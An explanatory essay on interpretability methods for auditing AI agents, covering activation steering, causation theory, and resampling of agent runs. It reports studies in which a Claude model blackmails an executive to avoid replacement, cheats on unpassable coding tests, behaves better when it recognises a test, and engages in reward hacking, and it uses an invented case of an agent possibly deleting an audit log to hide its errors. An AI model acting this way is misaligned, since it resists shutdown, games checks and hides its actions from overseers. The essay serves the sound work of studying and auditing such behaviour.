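Human gamblers tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, or "on paper", than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and averaged the difference in the model's activations at layer 18. The resulting direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some that another model had written.

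They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Average wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open", and the median change was zero at every steering strength. Differences between matched prompts in how strongly they activated the direction also didn't predict differences in the wagers.

These results give little reason to think that the direction controls risk-taking. But steering also had little effect when Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify outcomes as open or settled, a judgement much more closely related to the direction. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. (This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.) Steering may therefore have failed to change whether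 the model represented the outcome as open or settled. If so, the wagers don't show whether that information affects risk-taking.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives a better comparison, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The study examined the entropy of the model's output, which is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. The researchers grouped activations by this entropy and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the activations clearly encoded how uncertain the next prediction would be. The researchers then pushed activations in layers 4 to 20 towards 20 points on the curve, with target entropies ranging from 0 to 0.93 nats. (0.93 nats is about the entropy of a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens.) The output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

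The same model also encodes surprise, which is how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. Steering towards higher surprise raised the output entropy by roughly the amount of surprise added. Since a similar method worked on this closely related quantity, the failure with entropy was probably not due to a general fault in the method. However, the steering for surprise covered layers 0 to 39, which is an important difference between the two experiments. The entropy signal could be a by-product of computations that determine the output by another route, like a speedometer reading that reflects a car's speed without affecting it. Later layers may also have recomputed the signal after the edit.

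In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured readability and control at eight stages of training in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved during training. After only 1,000 training steps, probes could separate right answers from wrong ones with a score of at least 0.990, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the models' answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. It made answers worse in four, all early in training, and better in one.

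By the same measure, the largest model's own answers scored only 0.524 after those first 1,000 steps, so the probe may have been detecting something obvious in the prompt that the model hadn't yet learned to use. The steering tests were also insensitive. The largest effect in any test was 0.016 logits, while the noise level was 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models. Stronger pushes, up to the limit Xun had set in advance, made no difference, but they all went in one direction at one place in the network. A smaller replication on another model family gave similar results, but Xun rated it as weak.

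### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The clearest opposite case comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who felt that emotion. For every emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features of the stories.

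The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose, from safe to dangerous, changed the readings. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they aren't specific to Claude's own part in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply that the model has any subjective experience.

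In their first test of control, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned its choices into an Elo score for each activity, as in chess ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower. The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. In this test, an emotion's original link to preference was a good guide to its effect under steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors.

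The second test used a simulated company in which the model learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

| Steering, at 5% of the typical size of an activation | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
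| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

The vectors had similar effects on seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model's cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example of cheating under steering towards "desperate", the model's writing showed no obvious sign of desperation, so an auditor who read only the text would have missed the influence.

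These experiments show that steering can change how often the model misbehaves, but they give less information about why it blackmailed in 22% of the runs without steering. Steering away from "desperate" may push activations below their normal range, so the fall to 0% doesn't prove that desperation caused all of those cases. Prompts that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings, which fits that explanation, but the relation was imperfect and only six versions of the prompt were tested. Blackmail can also arise in other ways. Steering against "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations, while steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced it.

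Differences between the experiments may explain why small pushes worked here and larger ones failed elsewhere. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout long responses, so slight changes in the reasoning could accumulate, whereas Walsh and Barkett tried to change two numbers in a short answer. Sonnet 4.5 is also a far larger model than Gemma 3 4B and may rely more on these concepts.

### Steering against the suspicion of a test

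Researchers at Anthropic also used steering during the safety assessment of Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

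In a related experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic researchers picked features that had become much more prominent during alignment training and suppressed some of them through steering. Many of the features concerned fake or suspicious content. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on scenarios designed to tempt the model and on longer audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that awareness of being tested "accounts for a portion, but not all" of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Even with this awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

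The rise from 0% to 8% is evidence that something the vector affects was suppressing misbehaviour in the tests. It's harder to show that this was the model's suspicion of being tested, because a vector that made the model less careful in general, or less attentive to signs of harm, could have the same effect. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this research. For the same reason, 8% isn't necessarily the rate to expect in real use.

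One way to deal with this is to train a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, did this with a harmless habit, writing type hints in Python code. They first trained a model on documents that described it as using type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, then reinforced the habit in evaluation settings. Steering with a vector taken from the original model, before this training, made the trained model act during evaluations as it would in deployment. Because the researchers already knew the deployment behaviour, they could tell that steering had restored it rather than changed the model in some other way. However, the habit was artificial, and suspicion of being tested that emerges from ordinary training may not respond to steering in the same way.

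### Predicting which features will steer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a preliminary method for predicting which representations control a model's actions, which could save researchers a lot of work. The method is based on what each feature connects to later in the network. Labeling features by the texts that activate them can miss differences in their effects. For example, when asked for the color of grass, the model activated two features that both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

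The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features. The one that affected the answer led to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the other led to features for the numerical color codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. So a feature may control the answer to one prompt even if intervening on it has no effect on another.

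To test the idea more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would score 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one fed into, and 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature directly promoted. The improvement is modest, and ten groups are too few to show how general it is.

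The researchers also applied the method to several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, using a similar blackmail scenario. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but steering with the others did not. This matters for an audit because a label like "desperation" may fit both kinds of feature equally well.

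### What a failed intervention can prove

Suppose an investigator pushes the agent's activations away from "audit log" just before the delete command, and the agent deletes the log anyway. The agent may not have used the information, but there are several other explanations.

| Explanation for the failure | In the audit-log case | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| The push was too weak | The activation is still closer to "audit log" than to "video cache" | Push at least as far as the difference between matched prompts |
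| It came too late | The agent settled on the deletion 300 tokens earlier | Repeat it at earlier tokens and layers |
| The model has other copies | Later layers read the file name from the prompt again | Change all the copies, then reapply the probe in later layers |
| The outcome had little room to change | Deletion goes from 99.9% likely to 99% | Measure logits as well as actions |
| The direction suits the probe but not the model | The push leaves unchanged what later layers read | Replace the whole activation |

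The last problem can occur even with a perfect probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is unrelated noise. A probe with direction (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, since h₁ − h₂ = s. Suppose later layers compute h₁ + h₂, which equals s + 2n. Raising the signal by 1 raises their result by 1. But pushing the activation along the probe's direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so their result doesn't change. Steering with the probe therefore fails to show that the model uses the signal.

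Removing a direction and pushing along it can also give different results. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that distinguished questions about whether one thing caused another from the same questions with cause and effect reversed. Removing it eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's responses to the two versions, but pushing along it barely changed the accuracy of the answers. A researcher who tried only pushing could have concluded that the direction did not affect the model's responses.

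Their main claim, that models know answers they fail to give, is less secure. They report that probes on eight models recovered the right answers to questions with counterintuitive premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right at most 52.5% of the time. But they acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the format of the question. On new questions designed to remove such confounds, the probe and the larger Qwen model they tested were both right every time. Since the gap disappeared on these questions, the original result isn't good evidence for the claim.

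How much a failure should change an investigator's mind depends on the chance that the test would have succeeded if the model did use the information. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent used "audit log" or ignored it. If the information is unused, the test correctly shows no effect 95% of the time. If it is used, a weak test might detect this only 30% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the agent used the information is

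0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.42

which is hardly lower than the original 0.50. With a test that detects real use 95% of the time, the same failure would reduce the probability to 0.05.

The investigator can estimate this detection rate with a positive control, which applies the same kind of edit to information that the model is known to use. Okcu and colleagues had no known steering direction to use as a positive control for their model. They therefore conclude that their edits didn't reliably control the agent's moves, without claiming that the model doesn't use the information.

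In the audit-log case, the investigator should likewise report "no control shown", along with where the edit was made, how strong it was, and the smallest effect the test could have detected. A sensible next step is to rerun the agent on the video-cache version of the prompt, which removes the information from every layer, including any copies the investigator doesn't know about.

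## Explaining one particular decision in a long run

Rerunning the agent with a video cache in place of the audit log can show that the kind of file affects how often it deletes. But a factor that generally causes deletion may have played no part in the particular deletion under audit. Rain causes many road accidents, but a driver who crashed in the rain may have crashed because a tyre burst. Philosophers call the cause of a single event its actual cause.

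### Why delete rather than archive?

The investigator has to say what needs explaining before looking for the cause. "Why did the agent delete the log?" can be several questions, depending on the alternative the person asking has in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a difference between their causal histories. The answer can therefore be different for each alternative.

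| Question about the deletion | Cause (invented) | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Why delete the log rather than archive it? | The only place for an archive was the full disk | Attach a second disk |
| Why delete it rather than ask the operator? | The harness runs delete commands without approval, and nobody had told the agent to ask | Add "ask before deleting anything over 1 GB" |
| Why delete the log rather than the video cache? | A running program was using the cache | Stop the program |
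| Why delete it that night rather than a week later? | The backup needed the space that night | Postpone the backup |

All four answers can be true of the same deletion. "The model knew it was an audit log" doesn't answer any of the four questions, but it could help explain why the agent deleted this file when it would have spared a database of the same size.

A measurement also contains a contrast, even if the investigator didn't choose it deliberately. The patching example used the logit for "delete" minus the logit for "archive". If the nearly full disk raises both logits by 3, this difference stays the same and the disk seems irrelevant. If the investigator had measured "delete" against "ask" instead, and the disk didn't affect the logit for "ask", the difference would have grown by 3.

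### When removing a cause changes nothing

To test whether a factor caused an event, we can ask whether the event would have happened without it. This test fails when a second factor would have produced the same result.

Suppose the agent has two rules: delete files larger than 10 GB, and delete files that nobody has read for 90 days. The log meets both conditions. If the agent checks both rules for every file and deletes the file if either applies, the log's deletion is overdetermined. If the agent first deletes every file that the size rule covers and then applies the age rule to the rest, the case is one of pre-emption, because the log is deleted before the agent applies the age rule.

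The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave a definition of actual causation for such cases in "Causes and Explanations" (2005), and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The definition starts from a set of equations that state how each variable depends on others. In Halpern's version, X = x is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. X really had the value x, and the event really happened.
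2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, holding them at the values they actually had and changing X would have prevented the event.
3. No smaller part of X would satisfy the first two conditions. (X can be several variables taken together.)

Let S = 1 if the log is large, A = 1 if nobody has read it for 90 days, R = 1 if the age rule selects it, and D = 1 if the agent deletes it. In both versions, D = S or R. In the overdetermination version, R = A, and in the pre-emption version, R = (A and not S).

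| Change | Overdetermination | Pre-emption |
|---|---|---|
| The log is small | Deleted | Deleted |
| Somebody read the log last week | Deleted | Deleted |
| Both | Spared | Spared |
| The log is small, and R keeps its original value | Deleted, since R was 1 | Spared, since R was 0 |

In the pre-emption case, the last row makes the log's size an actual cause. Its age is not one, because no change to A alone prevents the deletion, whatever the investigator holds fixed. In the overdetermination case, size and age together are the cause and each is only a part of it. (The 2005 version counts each as a cause.)

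The first three rows are the same in both columns, so an investigator who edits only the facts about the file can't tell the two cases apart. They need to know what happened in between. If the agent ran each check as a separate command, the transcript shows whether the age check ever covered the log. If the model did everything in one forward pass, the investigator would have to find and patch the internal equivalent of R.

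The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Without R, both stories reduce to D = S or A, and the definition gives the same verdict for both, so an auditor who leaves out a step can get the wrong answer even from a correct definition. Whatever the verdict, a company that removes only the size rule will still lose the log because of the age rule.

### Triggers and training

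The log's size set off the deletion, but that doesn't explain why size has this effect on this agent. In *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the heating, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the system respond to a fall in temperature this way, such as an electrician wiring the thermostat to the heating.

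For a language model, the triggers are in the prompt and the tool results, and the main structuring cause is training. The system prompt and the harness are also partly structuring causes, since a developer may have set them up months before the run. An operator can change a trigger by rewording the request, but changing what training produced usually requires more training or a different model.

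Investigators also need different evidence for each kind of cause. They can test a trigger by rerunning the agent with an altered prompt, but to test a structuring cause they have to compare models with different training, which is expensive. They may also find no clear answer. After several Claude models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic searched for the origin of one model's biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause.

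### What chance leaves to explain

Suppose the investigator reruns the agent from the start of the original task, with nothing changed, and it deletes the log in 13% of runs. The other 87% had the same prompt and model, so it's not obvious what could explain the deletion.

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation has to show that the event was highly probable, which would leave this deletion unexplained. Peter Railton argued in 1978 that an improbable event is explained once we have described the chance process and the probability it gave the event. David Lewis took a position in between in "Causal Explanation" (1986). We can explain a chance event by describing the history that led to it, but we can't explain why the process gave this outcome rather than another that the same history allowed. (Software normally uses a pseudorandom generator, so there is strictly an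 answer: the generator produced a particular number. That answer is of no use to an auditor.)

On Lewis's view, the investigator can still ask why the chance was 13% and not close to zero, which is probably what the company most needs to know. They can also look for where in the run the chance rose by rerunning it from later and later points.

| Point in the run (invented figures) | Reruns that end in deletion |
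|---|---|
| Start | 13% |
| After the agent lists the files | 14% |
| After it writes that it will remove large files that no running program needs | 62% |
| After it puts the log on its list of candidates | 91% |
| After it writes the delete command | 100% |

The chance rises by 87 percentage points in total, 48 of them at a single sentence. There may be no further reason why the model wrote that sentence this time and something else most other times. But the investigator now knows which random choice mattered most, and can ask why a sentence like that had a real chance of appearing.

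Reruns also put limits on the probability that a particular factor mattered in this instance. Suppose replacing the log with a video cache cuts deletions from 13% to 1%. Imagine pairing each log run with a cache run that uses the same random draws. Out of every 100 pairs, 13 log runs end in deletion, and at most one of those would also have ended in deletion with the cache. The kind of file therefore made the difference in at least 12 of the 13, or 92%. If the swap cuts deletions only to 10%, the minimum is 3 of 13, or 23%. The true figure could still be as high as 100%, because the ten deletions with the cache might all come in pairs where the agent kept the log.

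A few runs can be misleading. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave a Minecraft-playing agent enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first try, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went looking for trees. This didn't happen again for more than 500 episodes. Switching off single outputs of the network's attention heads affected the agent's actions only when it was uncertain. A harmless outcome can be just as unrepresentative. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, a model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

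### Why long runs strain methods built for one prediction

Patching and attribution work best on a single prediction with a matched prompt. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that these methods depend on assumptions that agents often break, such as that a few components or positions in the text are responsible for the behaviour, and that the researcher has a stable baseline for comparison. An agent's context grows after every action, and its environment changes too. The methods also cover only the model's internals, although the same internal computation can succeed or fail depending on, for example, whether a website has changed.

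The agent may also make a wrong decision at step t − k, then carry out k steps correctly before anything visibly goes wrong at step t. An investigator who examines only step t will miss that decision. Aghzal and colleagues therefore separate surface-level failures from trajectory-level ones. An agent that leaves out a closing bracket when copying a command has made a surface-level error. An agent that searches Google and clicks through to Wikipedia for football statistics, when it should use espn.com, has made a trajectory-level error, because its commands are valid but its plan is wrong.

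Some of these difficulties are less severe than they sound. Even with a growing context, an investigator can take the recorded text at one step, change a word and patch between the two versions. The baseline becomes a problem when the investigator wants to follow the effects over later steps or doesn't know which word to change. Aghzal and colleagues accept that careful use of existing tools can give partial insights. They also argue that testing behaviour isn't enough, because it can show that an agent fails and when, but may miss rare failures.

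### A case study of invented web elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried the standard tools on a realistic failure. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained a summary of the page, a list of possible actions, and an instruction to choose only from that list. Over 300 episodes, the model took 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were invented, meaning they weren't on the list.

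One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax. The model tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which wasn't among its options. It could have clicked "Shop". Invented actions most often involved elements with names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", as if the model had decided what it wanted to do without checking what the page offered. (A miscopied action would also count as invented, so the 32.6% may include some surface-level errors.)

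A linear probe could predict whether the model would invent an action from its activations at the last token of the prompt. It scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has committed to the invented action before it begins to write. But they report no text-only baseline, so the probe may partly be detecting pages on which the model tends to go wrong. The result also doesn't show that the error began at an earlier step.

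They then tried to prevent the errors by changing the model's activations. In this table, the selector is the part of an action that identifies an element on the page.

| Intervention | Invented actions that became valid | Valid actions that became invented |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify attention in layer 22 and halve the MLP blocks in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Amplify attention in layers 22 and 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
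| Steer along the probe's direction at the start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same, half as strong again | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| The original strength, with the action list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The first row was the best result from a long search over components. Disturbing single components could make a valid action invalid, but it tended to produce gibberish rather than a plausible search box. The disturbances therefore probably didn't reproduce the natural error.

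Steering worked far better and is good evidence that the direction can affect the choice. However, the test was small. The success rates for the original format are all consistent with 41 invented actions, in which case 85.4% would be 35 of them. The effect also weakened when the researchers replaced the JSON list with a numbered one, so the direction seems to depend partly on how the prompt presents the options. Steering worked best after the model had already written a short thought and the type of action, which means it may correct a decision late without showing how the model reached it.

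To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, they took cases in which the model had written "Search" and added random noise to one part of the input at a time. Noise in the task description had little effect. Noise in the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.325, and restoring the clean activation at layer 27 brought back 0.36. But layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, where a patch always restores the answer, so only the drop is informative. It shows that the list matters, though the list is probably also much longer than the task description. It doesn't show which of the list's entries or properties led to "Search".

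The study also includes a real back-up cause. In about half of the steps where the model chose a valid action, it had used the same selector value at an earlier step. When the researchers corrupted the action list in these cases, the model could recover the value from its action history. Someone who tested only the list could conclude that the list did not affect the choice. As with the two deletion rules, the test doesn't show whether the model normally uses both sources or uses the history only when the list is corrupted.

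Finally, they tried to create matched pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list at the first step. The model invented an action in only 38% of these reruns and chose another valid one in the rest. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28.1% of the time, and the pages they had reached were quite different. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that patching between such runs isn't possible. That is convincing for later steps, but at the first step, 38% of the reruns provide pairs of prompts that differ in one list entry and lead to different kinds of action, which is close to what patching needs. Researchers could use these pairs to answer a narrow contrastive question, why the model invents an element when its preferred option is missing.

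A larger model might invent fewer elements or invent them for other reasons. In this model, the tools could predict the error and often prevent it, but they couldn't identify its cause in a given case.

### Rerunning the agent from the middle of a run

In resampling, the investigator treats the model as a whole and compares what it does under two versions of its history. This requires no matched pair of internal states. In the audit-log case, it would work as follows.

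1. Choose a point in the transcript before the deletion and restore the server to its state at that time.
2. Let the agent continue many times from the unchanged transcript, and record how often it deletes the log.
3. Change one thing, such as adding "keep all logs" to the operator's message.
4. Let the agent continue the same number of times from the edited transcript.
5. Compare the two rates.

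Small samples give rough estimates. If 13 of 100 continuations end in deletion, the true rate could easily be from 8% to 21%. The investigator would need about 320 continuations of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an edit that halves a 13% rate.

Step 2 is essential because an agent may do better on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this into a test of how well models diagnose other agents' failures. The model under test chooses a step and one replacement action. The score is

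ρ = (success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the agent's original action)

where both rates come from five continuations starting in the same restored state. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failed runs. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step cost it 17.1 points, so the best place for a repair is often earlier. As Canale and Soulis point out, an action that rescues a run need not correct the original mistake. A timely "archive" command could save the log even if everything had gone wrong 30 steps before.

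Reading the transcript can't replace these comparisons. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that labeling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They recommend freezing the environment and changing only the history the agent sees. The investigator might repair an earlier error, insert one, replace part of the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source.

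They also found that restoring the environment is harder than it looks. They saved copies of a simulated environment in 24 states and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a model. Tools in the simulation failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one, because the saved copies left out the position of the random-number generator. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault, nor would checking only the final outcomes, which never differed.

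### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply resampling to a model's written reasoning. To measure the importance of sentence S, they generate 100 continuations from just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence T in its place, and 100 from just after it. They discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S, judging this by a numerical measure of similarity. The importance of S is then

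importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T replaces S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. If the agent deletes the log in 62% of continuations with the sentence about large files and 8% without it, the importance is

0.08 ln(0.08 / 0.62) + 0.92 ln(0.92 / 0.38) ≈ 0.65

This number doesn't show the direction of the effect, so an auditor should report the two rates as well.

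In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first digit's binary form starts with a zero. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once, didn't reveal this sentence's importance because the model hadn't yet done the calculation. Across 20 reasoning traces on mathematics problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt tended to matter more than those that carried out calculations.

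A sentence that nearly always precedes a decision may have little influence on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning is decisive, so there is no one step at which it went wrong. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer and selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer parts of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences.

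### How resampling can mislead

A model may restate a sentence that the investigator has removed. If the agent drops "I will remove large files" but writes "the biggest files should go first" two sentences later, the removal will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling until the idea stays out of the whole trace. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They measure the sentence's effect only in traces where the idea never returns. In simulated blackmail scenarios, planning sentences then stood out from others that had previously seemed about equally important. Overdetermination is still a problem, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge it in their own method.

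Edits can also insert text that the model would be unlikely to write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other transcripts had average effects near zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. This is a strong reason to prefer the model's own text, but the researchers matched sentences by similarity of meaning, and the model's own sentences may express more than doubt. For example, "Maybe I should email the board instead" also proposes an alternative, which could account for part of the difference.

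When an agent acts on the world, editing its history can make the history inconsistent with its surroundings. If the investigator removes an earlier deletion from the transcript but leaves the file missing from the server, the agent will be in a situation that could never have occurred. The investigator may also be unable to restore the real environment. When Anthropic resampled several steps of its incidents, it had another Claude model write the tool results. It warns that both these simulated results and its edits to the transcripts may lead to unrepresentative behaviour.

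The computation required limits how thoroughly anyone can test a run this way. The reasoning traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence of an average trace would take 14,400 continuations and roughly 30 million tokens. An agent's run can be far longer, so investigators will usually have to choose a few points to test.

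The starting point also affects what can be learned from the reruns. Anthropic notes that when it resampled from late in a transcript, the model's earlier misbehaviour was still in the context, and the model may have misbehaved again partly because it was continuing what it had already done. Starting before the first bad action avoids this, but many of those reruns will never reach the decision in question, so they are better evidence of what the agent tends to do than of why it acted as it did this time.

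## Reasons a model had and reasons it acted on

Rerunning an agent can show which facts made it more likely to delete the log. But people who ask why it deleted the log often want to know the reason it acted on, and an agent can have a reason without acting on it.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point about people in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Suppose a woman sells her car. She needs money, and she also hates the car's colour. Either reason would make sense of the sale, but she may have sold the car only because she needed the money. The content of the two reasons doesn't determine which one she acted on. Davidson argued that she acted on the reason that caused her to sell the car. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason she acted on from one she merely had, and they haven't agreed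 on one.

Now suppose the audit log shows that the agent corrupted a database a week earlier. A probe detects "this log records my errors" in the agent's activations just before the delete command. The agent may still have deleted the log because it was the largest file. For Davidson, a reason combines a belief with a desire or other favourable attitude. The probe reading supports at most the belief. It doesn't show that the agent favoured hiding its errors, or that it deleted the log for that reason.

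Even if a reason causes a person's movement, the person may not have acted on that reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally.

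Something similar could happen with the agent. It reads the log, recognises its errors and writes several pages about them. To make room, the harness cuts the oldest part of the prompt, including the operator's order to keep all logs. The agent then deletes the log as ordinary clutter. The information that the log records its errors did cause the deletion, and removing that information from the activations would have prevented it, but the agent didn't delete the log to hide them.

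An investigator can test whether an agent deletes a log to hide its errors or only to clear clutter by checking whether it still deletes the log when it knows that the operator has a copy. An agent that wants to hide its errors would gain nothing by doing so, whereas one that is only clearing clutter would delete the log anyway. Davidson despaired of defining in general how a reason must cause an action for the agent to have acted on that reason, but a test like this may be enough for an audit.

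### Mistakes and misalignment

A person can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The agent freed 40 gigabytes and also destroyed the record of every command run on the server, but it may have recognised only that it was freeing space.

Model forensics uses a similar distinction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts definitions under which a harmful action is a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

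| Why the agent deleted the log (invented) | Encodes "the operator would object" | After a clear order to keep all logs | If the log records none of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the instruction | No | Spares the log | Still deletes it |
| It knew, but wanted to finish quickly | Yes | May or may not spare it | Still deletes it |
| It knew, and wanted to hide its errors | Yes | May or may not spare it | Probably spares it |

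A representation reading can support the claim that the agent knew the operator would object, if the probe detects that information and not just the kind of file. Under Harding's criteria, the investigator must also show that the model uses the information. The reading can't distinguish between the last two rows, which both count as misalignment but call for different safeguards. Only changing the situation can do that. In a test by Anthropic, investigator agents with activation-reading tools predicted the effects of such changes, made by editing the prompt, no better than agents that only read the transcript.

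A clear order not to delete the log is more informative if the agent disobeys it than if it obeys. If the agent deletes the log anyway, a simple misreading becomes hard to believe. If it obeys, it may have misread the earlier instruction, or it may have known what the operator wanted and given more weight to an explicit order than to a wish it had inferred.

### Six environments and a two-step protocol

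*Model Incrimination* presents six simulated tasks in which models do something worrying, as practice for investigating real incidents. In its protocol, investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about the cause, then test them, mainly by editing the prompt or the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for an action, the researchers accept an explanation when independent experiments support it. They found that reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, is strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones.

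An earlier case from *Why did my model do that* shows how the second step works. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to improve another company's email asking investors for money. That company's files included a legal review, which revealed that its main client was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle, for example by adding its concerns to the email. When the researchers replaced the review with mundane content, the model never blew the whistle.

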